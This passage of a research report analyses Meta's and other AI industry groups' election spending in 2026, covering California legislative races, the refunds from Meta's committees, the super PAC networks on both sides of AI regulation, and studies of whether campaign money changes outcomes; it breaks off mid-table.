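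The same caution applies to other AI donors' records. According to the tracker, every candidate AI groups supported in the 19 May primaries won, including an Oregon congresswoman who took 78% of the vote. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending on congressional races had gone to contested general elections. A group that spends mainly in safe seats should expect nearly all its candidates there to win in November, whether or not its advertising works.

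Even when Meta's money decides a race, the company benefits only to the extent that the winner would vote differently from the loser. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups back "kindred spirits" who already agree with them rather than trying to convert the unsympathetic. If both candidates in a Republican primary favor light regulation, Meta gets much the same vote in the legislature whoever wins. The loss in Andrade's district hurts Meta only if Alvelo Rivera votes differently on AI or data centers than Andrade would have.

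## What did Meta's money do in California?

Meta spent much more in California than in Texas and Illinois combined, and its side did better there than in Illinois. At least nine Democrats backed by business groups won seats in the state legislature in November 2026. News reports usually credit "Big Tech" with these wins, which is fair, but Meta was only one of several large donors, and the committee that spent the most was not Meta's.

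### Why Democrats ran against Democrats

Meta has its headquarters in California, which had already passed laws on frontier models and companion chatbots and was likely to pass more. CalMatters reported in March 2026 that state legislators had considered more than 50 bills to regulate AI since December 2024. Congress was deadlocked and President Trump opposed AI regulation, so California was one of the few places where strict new rules could pass.

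Democrats have such a large majority in the legislature that Republicans have little influence. The main contest is between moderate and left-leaning Democrats, according to CalMatters' *Progressives vie with ‘mod squad’ for power in California Legislature* (2022). An ordinary bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, where Democrats held 60 seats before the 2026 election. If no Republican voted for a bill, 20 Democrats could defeat it by withholding their votes.

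*Moderate Democrats Show Influence in Key Policy Areas* (2021), from the California Chamber of Commerce, credits a group of moderate Democrats with helping to stop bills that employers disliked during a week when the Assembly had 277 bills on its agenda. The chamber had an interest in praising its allies, but the account shows why a company might spend money to elect a moderate Democrat instead of a progressive one.

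California's "top-two" primary also affects where donors spend. All the candidates for a seat, whatever their party, appear on one ballot in June, and the top two advance to November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). Even a candidate who wins more than half the vote in June has to run again in November, according to *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners* (2026), a blog post on the Assembly primaries.

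Suppose three Democrats and one Republican run in a district where 60% of voters are Democrats. The Republican gets 40% in the June primary and advances to November. If the Democrats get 25%, 22% and 13%, the one with 25% also advances and will almost certainly win the seat. A three-point lead in June, when fewer people vote, in effect decides who represents the district.

If the Republican vote is small or split, two Democrats can advance to the November election instead. Republicans must then choose between them or skip the race, and those who vote will often prefer the moderate. In October 2026, outside groups were spending heavily on races between two Democrats and on competitive races between a Democrat and a Republican, according to CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026).

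California law caps an individual's gift to a legislative candidate at $5,900 per election, so large donors rely on independent expenditures. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) report in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that these exceeded $128 million in legislative races by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. They found that technology interests had supplied at least 20% of the contributions to the groups doing the spending.

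### Three pots of money

In the CalMatters analysis *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*, Wolffe (2026) reported that California Leads spent $17 million supporting moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, and Grow California, another new committee, spent $24 million. Together they accounted for 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative races. META California, the committee Meta set up in 2025, is separate from both.

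| Committee | Main donors | Known spending | Meta's part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Meta | at least $1.8 million | all of it | Steyer for Governor, FPPC |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | about $17 million | at least $5 million | Wolffe, CalMatters |
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and Tim Draper | about $24 million | none known | Wolffe |

META California's best-known spending was about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, for governor. The figure comes from the campaign of Tom Steyer, a rival Democrat. *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs* reported a first payment of $950,000, and *Steyer Highlights Special Interests Buying Becerra and Keeping Costs High* reported a second of $245,000. Both campaign statements attribute the money to Meta without distinguishing the company from its committee.

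Meta may have been more worried about Steyer than keen on Becerra. Steyer promised to tax AI and regulate data centers, according to Steyer for Governor's *Chevron, Meta, PG&E*. His campaign complained that Becerra had struggled to explain how he would regulate AI. A company that wants light rules could reasonably prefer a candidate with vague plans to one who has promised strict rules.

Meta's contribution was small for a governor's race. Steyer's campaign said that corporations and special interests had spent $53 million against him, about 44 times what Meta gave. *California Election Results 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker, shows that Becerra finished first in June with 28.1% of the vote and the Republican Steve Hilton second with 24.7%, which eliminated Steyer. With so much other money involved, Meta can't have made much difference to that result. A committee sponsored by labor and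 community health organisations also supported Becerra, so Meta and some unions were on the same side.

META California also gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond measure for veterans' and affordable housing, according to the state's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each gave the campaign $500,000, although OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing sides in the national fight over AI rules. Meta's donation may have earned it some goodwill, but it had no obvious connection to AI regulation.

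The two payments total about $1.8 million. Meta had put $20 million into META California and later took back $3 million, which leaves roughly $15 million that the committee could have spent on other California races or kept.

Meta's share of California Leads is harder to calculate. Meta and Google each gave $5 million at first, so the committee needed nearly $7 million more to spend $17 million. The FPPC's list of 18 November 2026 still names Meta and Google as the committee's top donors but doesn't show how much either had given in total.

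Meta therefore supplied at least $5 million, or 29% of what the committee spent. Its share was about $8.5 million if the two companies kept splitting the spending evenly, and nearly $12 million if Meta paid for all of the later spending. An even split seems most likely, because the companies started that way and neither had much reason to pay for the other. Even the lowest figure, added to the $1.8 million, is more than three times what Meta's committees spent in Texas and Illinois by the end of March.

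Meta also spent money indirectly. The FPPC lists it as a top donor to the California Medical Association's committee for independent expenditures. That committee gave $100,000 to a group supporting Sara Deen in Assembly District 66 and $75,000 to one supporting David Penaloza in District 68. The committee pools its donations, so nobody can say which dollars were Meta's. The California Teachers Association's committee gave $300,000 to Deen's group, so Meta's money may again have ended up on the same side as a union's.

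Grow California gets most of its money from Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who co-founded Ripple, and Draper, a venture capitalist. According to Smith's (2026) Bloomberg column, *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*, Larsen has been open about wanting to reduce the influence of labor unions. He also opposed a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth. Simple News Channel reported that Larsen said he had started Grow California before the tax proposal, which he called a "gift" because it "woke up the sleeping giant". Grow California often supported the same candidates as California Leads, but Larsen had his own reasons.

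### The race in Assembly District 67

District 67 stretches from Cerritos, in Los Angeles County, to Anaheim, in Orange County. Its Democratic assemblywoman, Sharon Quirk-Silva, had reached her term limit, which left the seat open in 2026.

Ada Briceño, a former hotel worker, was co-president of the hotel workers' union Unite Here Local 11 and had led the Orange County Democratic Party. The California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed her. Her main opponent was Mark Pulido, a Democrat from the Cerritos city council. Quirk-Silva endorsed Ali Taj, a former mayor of Artesia. In April, Briceño's internal polling showed her well ahead of Pulido.

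Interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, according to Wolffe. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen.

Voice of OC (2026), a local news site, examined the filings in May. By then, outside groups had spent more than $3.8 million promoting Pulido and about $952,000 attacking Briceño, while outside groups supporting her had spent $283,000. California Leads had already spent over $1.2 million, nearly all of what it would spend by the end of the month. Grow California had spent $1.6 million and later doubled that.

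Hews (2026), the publisher of a Cerritos newspaper, added up the filings again on 29 May, four days before the vote. The main spenders were:

| Spender | Side | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Pulido | more than $3.2 million | Hews |
| California Leads | Pulido | about $1.26 million | Hews |
| Airbnb's committee | Pulido | nearly $1 million | Hews |
| Hotel association's committees | Pulido | nearly $900,000 | Hews |
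| Advance California (apartment owners and life sciences companies) | Pulido | more than $700,000 | Hews |
| State chamber of commerce's committee | Pulido | more than $325,000 | Hews |
| Uber's committee | Pulido | more than $264,000 | Hews |
| Hawaiian Gardens casino interests | Briceño | about $287,000 | Hews |
| Commerce casino interests | Briceño | about $261,000 | Hews |
| Unite Here Local 11 | Briceño | more than $200,000 | Hews |

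Spending on "Pulido's side" includes attacks on his opponents. Hews counted about $5 million for Pulido, nearly $3 million against Briceño and $325,000 against Taj. His figures are lower than Wolffe's, partly because he stopped counting before the end. One hotel association committee eventually spent more than $1 million supporting Pulido, according to Transparency USA.

Briceño's three main outside supporters together spent about $750,000. Her own campaign spent $974,076, according to Transparency USA's *Ada Briceño*, and its donors included several unions. Pulido's campaign spent less, about $600,000. Including outside spending, however, Pulido's side had about $9.8 million, nearly six times the roughly $1.7 million on Briceño's side.

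Meta paid for a small part of this. Half of California Leads' spending would be about $630,000, or 7% of the $9.2 million. If Meta had stayed out and nobody had replaced its money, Pulido's side would still have had about five times as much as Briceño's.

Most of the other donors had little interest in AI. Hotel owners negotiate with the union Briceño helped lead, and Airbnb and the apartment owners were more likely concerned about housing and rental rules. The race is therefore weak evidence of how voters in the district felt about AI regulation. Meta and Google joined a broad business campaign against a union leader, so their money probably had more effect than it would have had in a fight over AI alone.

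Pulido got through the primary and won the seat in November. Briceño blamed her defeat on outside money, saying Pulido had advanced "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". This is plausible, since Briceño went from a comfortable lead in April to a loss. But a candidate's own poll is weak evidence of a lead, and Pulido might have gained ground anyway as voters began to pay attention. Briceño also faced other opponents, including Taj, whose campaign had spent more than $338,000 by mid-April.

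### From a bad June to a good November

Two days after the June primaries, Smith called the technology industry the clear loser. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported that most of the industry's preferred candidates had fallen short, although its super PACs had won some notable victories.

Those victories included several for California Leads and Grow California, which the Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* called the most successful of the groups with technology money. The Phoenix Project, which criticizes such groups, argues that the industry's unpopularity hurts it in statewide races, where voters hear a lot about the candidates and their donors. It also argues that $1 million is a "drop in the bucket" in a race for governor but can matter in a local one. District 67 fits this explanation. California Leads spent about as much there as Meta spent on the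 governor's race, and supplied about 13% of the money on Pulido's side.

In November, almost all the candidates favoured by the new technology committees won. Wolffe counted at least nine business-backed Democrats headed to the legislature, after Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on races. Many of them had beaten more progressive, union-backed opponents. Several Republican legislators also lost their seats in the national swing to the Democrats, but the swing did not help progressive Democrats against moderate ones.

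One of the winners was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember. A committee with Meta's money supported her, according to *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026), a Fresno newspaper's version of the same article. The committee could be either META California or California Leads.

KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) cites political analysts who said the committees had won mostly by supporting Democrats in safe seats. In those seats, the money could have mattered only in the June primary, unless two Democrats faced each other in November. A count of November winners also leaves out any candidates the committees had backed who lost in the primary.

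The clearest defeat for technology money was in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. Jackie Elward, a progressive city councilmember from Rohnert Park with union support, beat Eric Lucan, a Marin County supervisor and fellow Democrat. A super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million supporting Lucan. That description of the PAC matches Grow California, not the committees Meta funded.

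Elward had not looked like the favourite early on. By 24 April she had raised $254,000, less than each of three other Democrats, including Lucan with $392,000, according to a CalMatters voter guide (2026). But committees formed to support her later received $1.575 million in contributions, according to the FPPC, about twice what Briceño's main outside supporters spent.

The money supporting Lucan also became a central issue in the race, and Elward told voters that billionaires should have no part in choosing their representative. Briceño had made the same complaint in District 67, accusing the donors of trying to "buy our seat", and lost. The difference may be that Elward's side could afford to repeat the message, though two races in very different districts are not enough to be sure. Lucan's supporters outspent Elward's by about two and a half to one, while Briceño's outside supporters were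 outspent by about twelve to one.

### How Meta and its opponents described the spending

Meta said the money was for electing candidates of any party who "support and defend the American tech industry". In 2025 it gave to legislators of both parties, but California Leads spent its $17 million on moderate Democrats, which makes sense in a state where Republicans can't pass or block much by themselves. The industry's more general defence, according to Johnson and Kimelman, is that technology companies are speaking up for themselves like any other interest group.

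Opponents described the spending as an attempt to buy the legislature. CalMatters' *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), a guest commentary, accused wealthy donors of handpicking legislators. Kevin Liao, a spokesman for Steyer, said Meta was supporting Becerra to protect its profits while laying off thousands of workers. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a non-profit that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that the companies had to spend so much because "people don't like them very much".

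The comparison with other interest groups is partly right, because unions also spend heavily. In District 68, a union committee supporting Jessie Lopez raised $2.455 million from its top donors. A business committee supporting Penaloza raised less than half as much, including $100,000 from California Leads. In Kern County, according to CalMatters (2026), a committee sponsored by the Service Employees International Union spent $197,000 against Andrae Gonzales, a Democrat, while California Leads spent $516,000 supporting him. That was nearly as much as the $537,000 Gonzales's own campaign had raised.

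California Leads and Grow California could also spend directly from their general funds, so committees formed for one race don't show the full balance of spending. Their combined $41 million was more than 16 times what Lopez's union committee raised. A union also has to collect its money from members and divide it among many causes. The California Teachers Association's committee alone put $60.5 million into Proposition 3, a tax measure to fund schools and health care. Meta could match that with less than a day's profit, so its spending in California is limited only by how much it wants to spend.

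## Why did Meta take back $25 million, and did other AI donors retreat too?

Meta has not explained why its committees returned $25 million in July and August 2026. The most likely reason is that the committees had far more money than they were spending on the kind of races Meta wanted to enter. Other AI donors also held back, but mostly those who favoured light rules. Leading the Future, the largest network on that side, spent heavily in the primaries and much less in the general election, and one of its main donors called off a second $25 million gift. Donors who wanted stricter rules were still adding money that summer.

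### The refunds

The New York Times reported the refunds on 16 October, 18 days before the election. According to Anastasakos's summary of that report, the American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million to Meta in two payments, in July and August, and META California refunded $3 million in August. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions. Quarterly reports to the tax authority for July to September are due in mid-October, which may explain why the news came out so late.

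| Committee | Meta paid in | Refunded | Left | Share refunded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million | 49% | Anastasakos |
| META California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million | 15% | Anastasakos |
| Both | $65 million | $25 million | $40 million | 38% | Anastasakos |

The $40 million covers only the two large committees. It leaves out the $5 million or more that Meta gave to California Leads, its direct gifts to candidates and parties, and possibly the $5.5 million that the two party committees received in early 2026. With those included, Meta's net contribution to state elections was at least $45 million and perhaps more than $50 million.

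Meta's four committees are documented as having spent only about $4.5 million of the $40 million: roughly $2 million in Texas and Illinois, $1.8 million in California, and a little over $600,000 that the two large committees used in 2025. The true total is probably a good deal higher, because this count leaves out most states and may miss much of META California's spending. But it is unclear whether the committees had spent the rest by election day, 3 November, and some of it may still be in their accounts.

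Even after the refunds, this is by far Meta's largest election effort. The $40 million is about 13 times the company's two convention gifts and its inaugural gift combined.

### Possible reasons

Meta's committees spent slowly from the start. According to TechStory, a technology news site, the umbrella committee spent just over $329,000 in 2025, mainly on polling, consultants and lawyers, and META California began 2026 with about $19.7 million of its $20 million. By the end of March, the two party committees had spent about $2.05 million on the races of 16 candidates, or roughly $128,000 per candidate. At that rate, $45 million would have covered the races of about 350 candidates.

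Those races were mostly primaries in safe seats. Most states had held their primaries by the end of August, so the umbrella committee had fewer useful ways to spend its money. This explanation fits the uneven refunds well. In California, two Democrats can face each other in November, so a committee still had good uses for its money, and META California kept 85% of what Meta had given it.

A shortage of suitable races doesn't fully explain the refunds, however, because the committees could have kept the money for 2027 and 2028. Meta may have preferred to hold the unused money itself. It gave up little by taking the money back, since it can donate an unlimited amount again at any time, so the refunds are weak evidence that Meta has lost interest in state elections.

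The refunds may also partly reflect a change in how Meta moved its money. Filings in Texas and Illinois name Meta, not the umbrella committee, as the donor to its party committees. If Meta had decided to fund those committees directly, the umbrella committee would have needed less money, and "adjustments" would be a fair description of the refunds. But the party committees' known receipts were only a quarter of the $22 million, so this could explain the whole refund only if Meta made large direct payments that nobody has reported.

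Critics of the industry attribute the retreat to public hostility to AI and data centers. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Meta had some reason to worry by July. Three of the four candidates it backed in Illinois had lost. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican lawmaker whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his state Senate race after attacking AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

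The lack of suitable races explains the refunds better than public opinion does, though public opinion may have made Meta more selective in other states. Voters' hostility to AI is a better reason to leave AI out of advertisements than to stop buying them, and Meta's best-known advertisement was already about taxes. Business groups also kept spending in California, where California Leads used Meta's money to help elect moderate Democrats in November.

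Meta's August settlement with 52 attorneys general is a weaker explanation, because the umbrella committee made its first refund in July and Meta announced the settlement on 26 August. Meta may already have been expecting to settle, but it did not need the cash, since $25 million is about 0.13% of the most it could owe under the deal.

Meta may instead have turned its attention to Washington. On 23 July, before the August refunds, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced his bill to override some state AI laws. On 29 September Zuckerberg joined other technology executives at the White House to sign President Trump's voluntary accord on AI. Anastasakos also cites a Washington Post report that Meta gave $5 million towards Trump's ballroom.

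There is little sign, though, that Meta moved the $25 million into federal politics. The company spends about that much on federal lobbying in a year, so putting it all into lobbying would have roughly doubled the budget. The totals on contributions.fyi show no such jump through September 2026, although they seem to cover only part of Meta's lobbying. Meta's interest in federal law was also not new. Reports filed for the company since January 2025 name the App Store Accountability Act, a federal version of the age-check law it wants, six times.

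A staff change in October has a similar problem as an explanation for the refunds. Shortly before an election that Democrats were expected to win, Meta's Republican policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced that he was leaving (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*). Meta may have wanted someone with better ties to Democrats, but that would not explain refunds made months earlier. If Meta expected a Democratic Congress to be less willing to override state laws, it had more reason to care about state legislatures.

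### Leading the Future, Public First and Fairshake

The two main AI networks concentrate on Congress, where Meta's committees don't spend. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network has also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, a state that KERA News (2026) described as a hotspot in the fight over state AI laws.

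Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless there are adequate federal ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, which can spend on elections.

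Both networks accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. They disagree mainly over how far federal law should displace state law, and on that question Meta is closer to Leading the Future.

Both networks copied much of their strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised a very large sum before the 2024 elections and used it to attack candidates who wanted strict rules for its industry and to support friendly candidates of both parties. After Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit. The campaign against him was partly meant to frighten other senators, since a legislator who fears $40 million of attack ads may vote differently without the super PAC spending anything.

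Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors were closely following this model. It estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre campaigns for stricter limits on political money, so it isn't neutral, but the similarity is hard to dispute. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and had picked its first big target by March.

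### The Alex Bores race

That target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI law, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

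Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but it gained very little on policy because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First, which supported Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The race is therefore poor evidence that either side's money could decide an election, although Bores might have lost by more without Public First's help.

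Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), published just before the vote, that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might take a position on AI regulation.

The message was unclear. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat, and one critic quoted by Axios took its silence as a sign that the group knew it had not caused his loss. Bores, who had reason to look for some good in the result, said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept. The $8.1 million of attacks did turn him from a little-known assemblyman into one of the country's best-known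 advocates of AI regulation, which Leading the Future can't have wanted.

### Greg Brockman's cancelled gift

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it said the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but the money did not come. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that he had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He wrote that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become for people at the company. The New York Times reported the message on 30 September.

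OpenAI had been trying to distance itself from the group, and ten days before Brockman's message it said that no outside political group represented its views. Some employees had criticised his first gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July a number of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC on the other side. The alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for his change of mind. That is plausible, since he gave much the same reason, though he had also said in May that he disagreed with some of the spending decisions of the group he had funded.

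Brockman declined to make a second payment and told his staff why, while Meta took back money it had already paid and would not discuss it. Nobody has reported that Meta's employees objected to its committees. The sums were the same, but the main thing the two decisions have in common is timing. They came within a few weeks of each other, and by midsummer AI donors had seen a season of primaries and could judge what their money was buying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

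Money on the other side was still growing. In July, Public First Action began a $15 million project to win conservatives' support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Not all of that would pay for election advertising, but the project suggests that not everyone with an interest in AI was giving up on politics.

### The general election

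By late October the two networks had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, about a sixth of what they had spent in the primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). In mid-July, when Leading the Future had $31 million in hand, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had predicted that AI groups would spend heavily through November. Leading the Future still had $34 million in its accounts at its last report before the vote.

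Most of the general-election money went to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, which works out to roughly $3 million. That figure may miss some activity because it covers only direct spending. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

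Sledge's explanation is that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. He also suggested that they were content to buy a few allies in Congress, since a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. Another possible reason is that a group seeking allies in both parties can take sides in a Republican primary without offending Democrats. Helping a Republican win a close general election might deprive Democrats of control of Congress, and they would hold that against the group. Primaries are also usually cheaper and draw fewer voters, so the same money has more effect.

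The groups did spend money on some close races, and they lost most of them. The table below gives results from White’s *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and from Stan. It includes some groups’ earlier spending in the primaries.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost | White, Stan |
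| Michigan, Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost | White |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost | White |
| Alabama, House District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost | White |
| North Carolina, House District 1 | $509,000 for and $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost | White |
| Colorado, House District 8 | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost | White |
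| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won | White |

South Carolina was the industry's largest bet on a competitive general election. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future supported Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", which suggests that the Andrews campaign thought attacks over data centers would work. Andrews won in a state that usually elects Republicans. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win.

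It is hard to say how much the spending helped. Democrats also won Senate races that autumn in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, so a Republican in a close race was likely to lose regardless of who paid for the advertisements. Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado, where it opposed Evans, but Marques, whom it had supported in his Alabama primary, lost in November. The results show that a few million dollars could not protect a candidate from a national swing.

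The swing also affected seats that had looked safe. In March, Axios reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $500,000 on each of its first three Republican primaries and won them all, in districts that all but guaranteed it three new allies in Congress. One of the winners, Buckhout, later lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their favor.

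AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign, according to White's tracker. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, a large sum to have left after losing close races. This suggests that the network, like Meta's committees, had too few promising places to spend its money, whether or not it was also reluctant to spend more.

Fairshake did not hold back, but it did no better. It spent most of the crypto industry's $64 million in Ohio trying to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Fairshake later said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It also found that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.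 In competitive general-election races, Fairshake lost three out of four.

Those losses matter to AI donors because they had copied Fairshake's method. Much of Fairshake's influence came from legislators' fear of what it could do to them, and Brown's return gave them less reason to fear it. However, White's figures for money lost in close races combine the two industries, and most of that money came from crypto. The AI groups lost much less in November, mainly because they had risked much less.

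### How Meta's method differed

Meta's committees were designed for smaller races that attract less attention. Leading the Future spent at least $500,000 on each of its first three House primaries, while Meta spent an average of about $27,000 on each Texas state House member it supported. Few voters follow state House races closely, and a single donor can account for a large share of the spending without being widely noticed.

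The documented ads from Meta's own committees praised the candidates Meta wanted and did not attack their opponents, while Leading the Future spent its largest sum of the primaries against Bores. The distinction is less clear in California, where business groups on the same side as California Leads spent nearly $3 million attacking Ada Briceño. Running favourable ads, mostly for incumbents and candidates for open seats, makes Meta few enemies but also does little to frighten legislators. One who wants strict AI rules could look at Meta's record in Texas and Illinois and reasonably conclude that the worst the company would do is ignore them.

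The other difference is who controls the money. Leading the Future pools gifts from several donors. When Brockman changed his mind, he stopped giving, but the $25 million he had already paid stayed with the network. Meta was the only large donor to its committees, and one of its vice-presidents headed META California, so Meta could change course in the middle of an election year and get the money back within weeks.

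## Can spending on this scale change state AI policy?

Election money can influence state AI laws by changing who sits in the legislature, by making legislators want a donor's help or fear its opposition, or by making them more willing to listen to the donor's lobbyists. The research suggests Meta's committees had a realistic chance of changing the outcome of a few little-noticed primaries. There is much less reason to expect different laws as a result, and most of the newcomers Meta's money helped elect had not yet taken office in early December 2026.

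### Changing who wins

In an ordinary general election, campaign advertising persuades almost nobody. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined 40 field experiments on real campaigns with nine of their own. Most compared randomly chosen voters whom a campaign contacted with voters it left alone. The average effect of contact in the last two months before a general election was close to zero. Their best guess was that contact wins over one voter in 800, and the most optimistic reading of the evidence was one in 175. Earlier contact did change opinions, but the effect wore off before election day.

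Kalla and Broockman attribute this largely to party labels, which most voters follow in general elections regardless of what else they hear. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters have less information to guide their choice and advertising can influence them more. The average effect in primaries was about 4.5 percentage points.

That figure is uncertain, since it rests on seven estimates and its margin of error runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points. One of the seven, an effect of 42 points, came from a candidate knocking on doors, which a super PAC can't buy. The two most precise estimates, 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for recorded phone calls, came from methods closer to what Meta's committees paid for. An average Texas House district has roughly 13,000 Republican primary voters. If mail reached all of them and raised a candidate's share by 1.4 points, the candidate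 would gain about 180 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

Television advertising may have more effect. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018. Showing an advertisement once had two to four times as much effect in races for governor and Congress as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in races for offices such as state treasurer and attorney general. Surveys suggested that this is because voters know less about these candidates and hold weaker opinions of them. The study didn't cover state legislative races, but voters generally know even less about those candidates, so the effect could be at least as large. Meta's largest spending in Texas was on the comptroller's race, which is similar to the treasurers' races in the study, although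 Meta's committee bought mainly digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

The 2010 *Citizens United* ruling offers another kind of evidence. Before it, 23 states banned independent expenditures by companies, and 15 of those also banned them by unions. The ruling ended the bans in all 23 states and left the rules elsewhere unchanged, so researchers can compare how election results shifted in the two groups. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) found in *The Business of American Democracy* that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points overall and by 10 or more in several states. Their data covered more than 38,000 state legislative races, according to their summary on the Election Law Blog.

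Nour Abdul-Razzak, Carlo Prato and Stephane Wolton studied a longer period, 1990 to 2015. According to Craig (2017) in Columbia University's magazine, they found that Republicans' vote share in the affected states was three to four points higher than it would otherwise have been. Their paper, *After Citizens United* (2020), assumes that outside advertising changes how much weight voters give to a candidate's own qualities compared with the party label. In *The Impact of Money in Politics on Labor and Capital*, Akey, Babina and colleagues (2022) found more political turnover in the affected states and, to their surprise, higher labor income. They attribute both to increased political competition.

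These results are good evidence that outside money can change who wins state races. But they measure what happened when every company in a state could suddenly spend, which is very different from the effect of one donor. Republican gains are also a poor guide to what Meta would get, because Meta supports candidates of both parties.

### What a seat costs

State legislative races cost little compared with what Meta can afford. The table below shows how many races Meta could cover with $65 million, and with the $40 million left after the refunds, if it matched the usual spending in each. The Texas costs come from Transparency USA's *How much does it cost to win a seat* and Ballotpedia's *Results in the five Texas House Republican primaries* (2022). The Illinois figure is an average based on AdImpact's *2022 midterms state legislature elections deep dive*. The California costs come from Ballotpedia's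 *results in the top five most expensive California State Assembly elections* and Idyllwild Town Crier's *Assembly race costs millions* (2025).

| Kind of race | Cost of one | Races for $40 million | Races for $65 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
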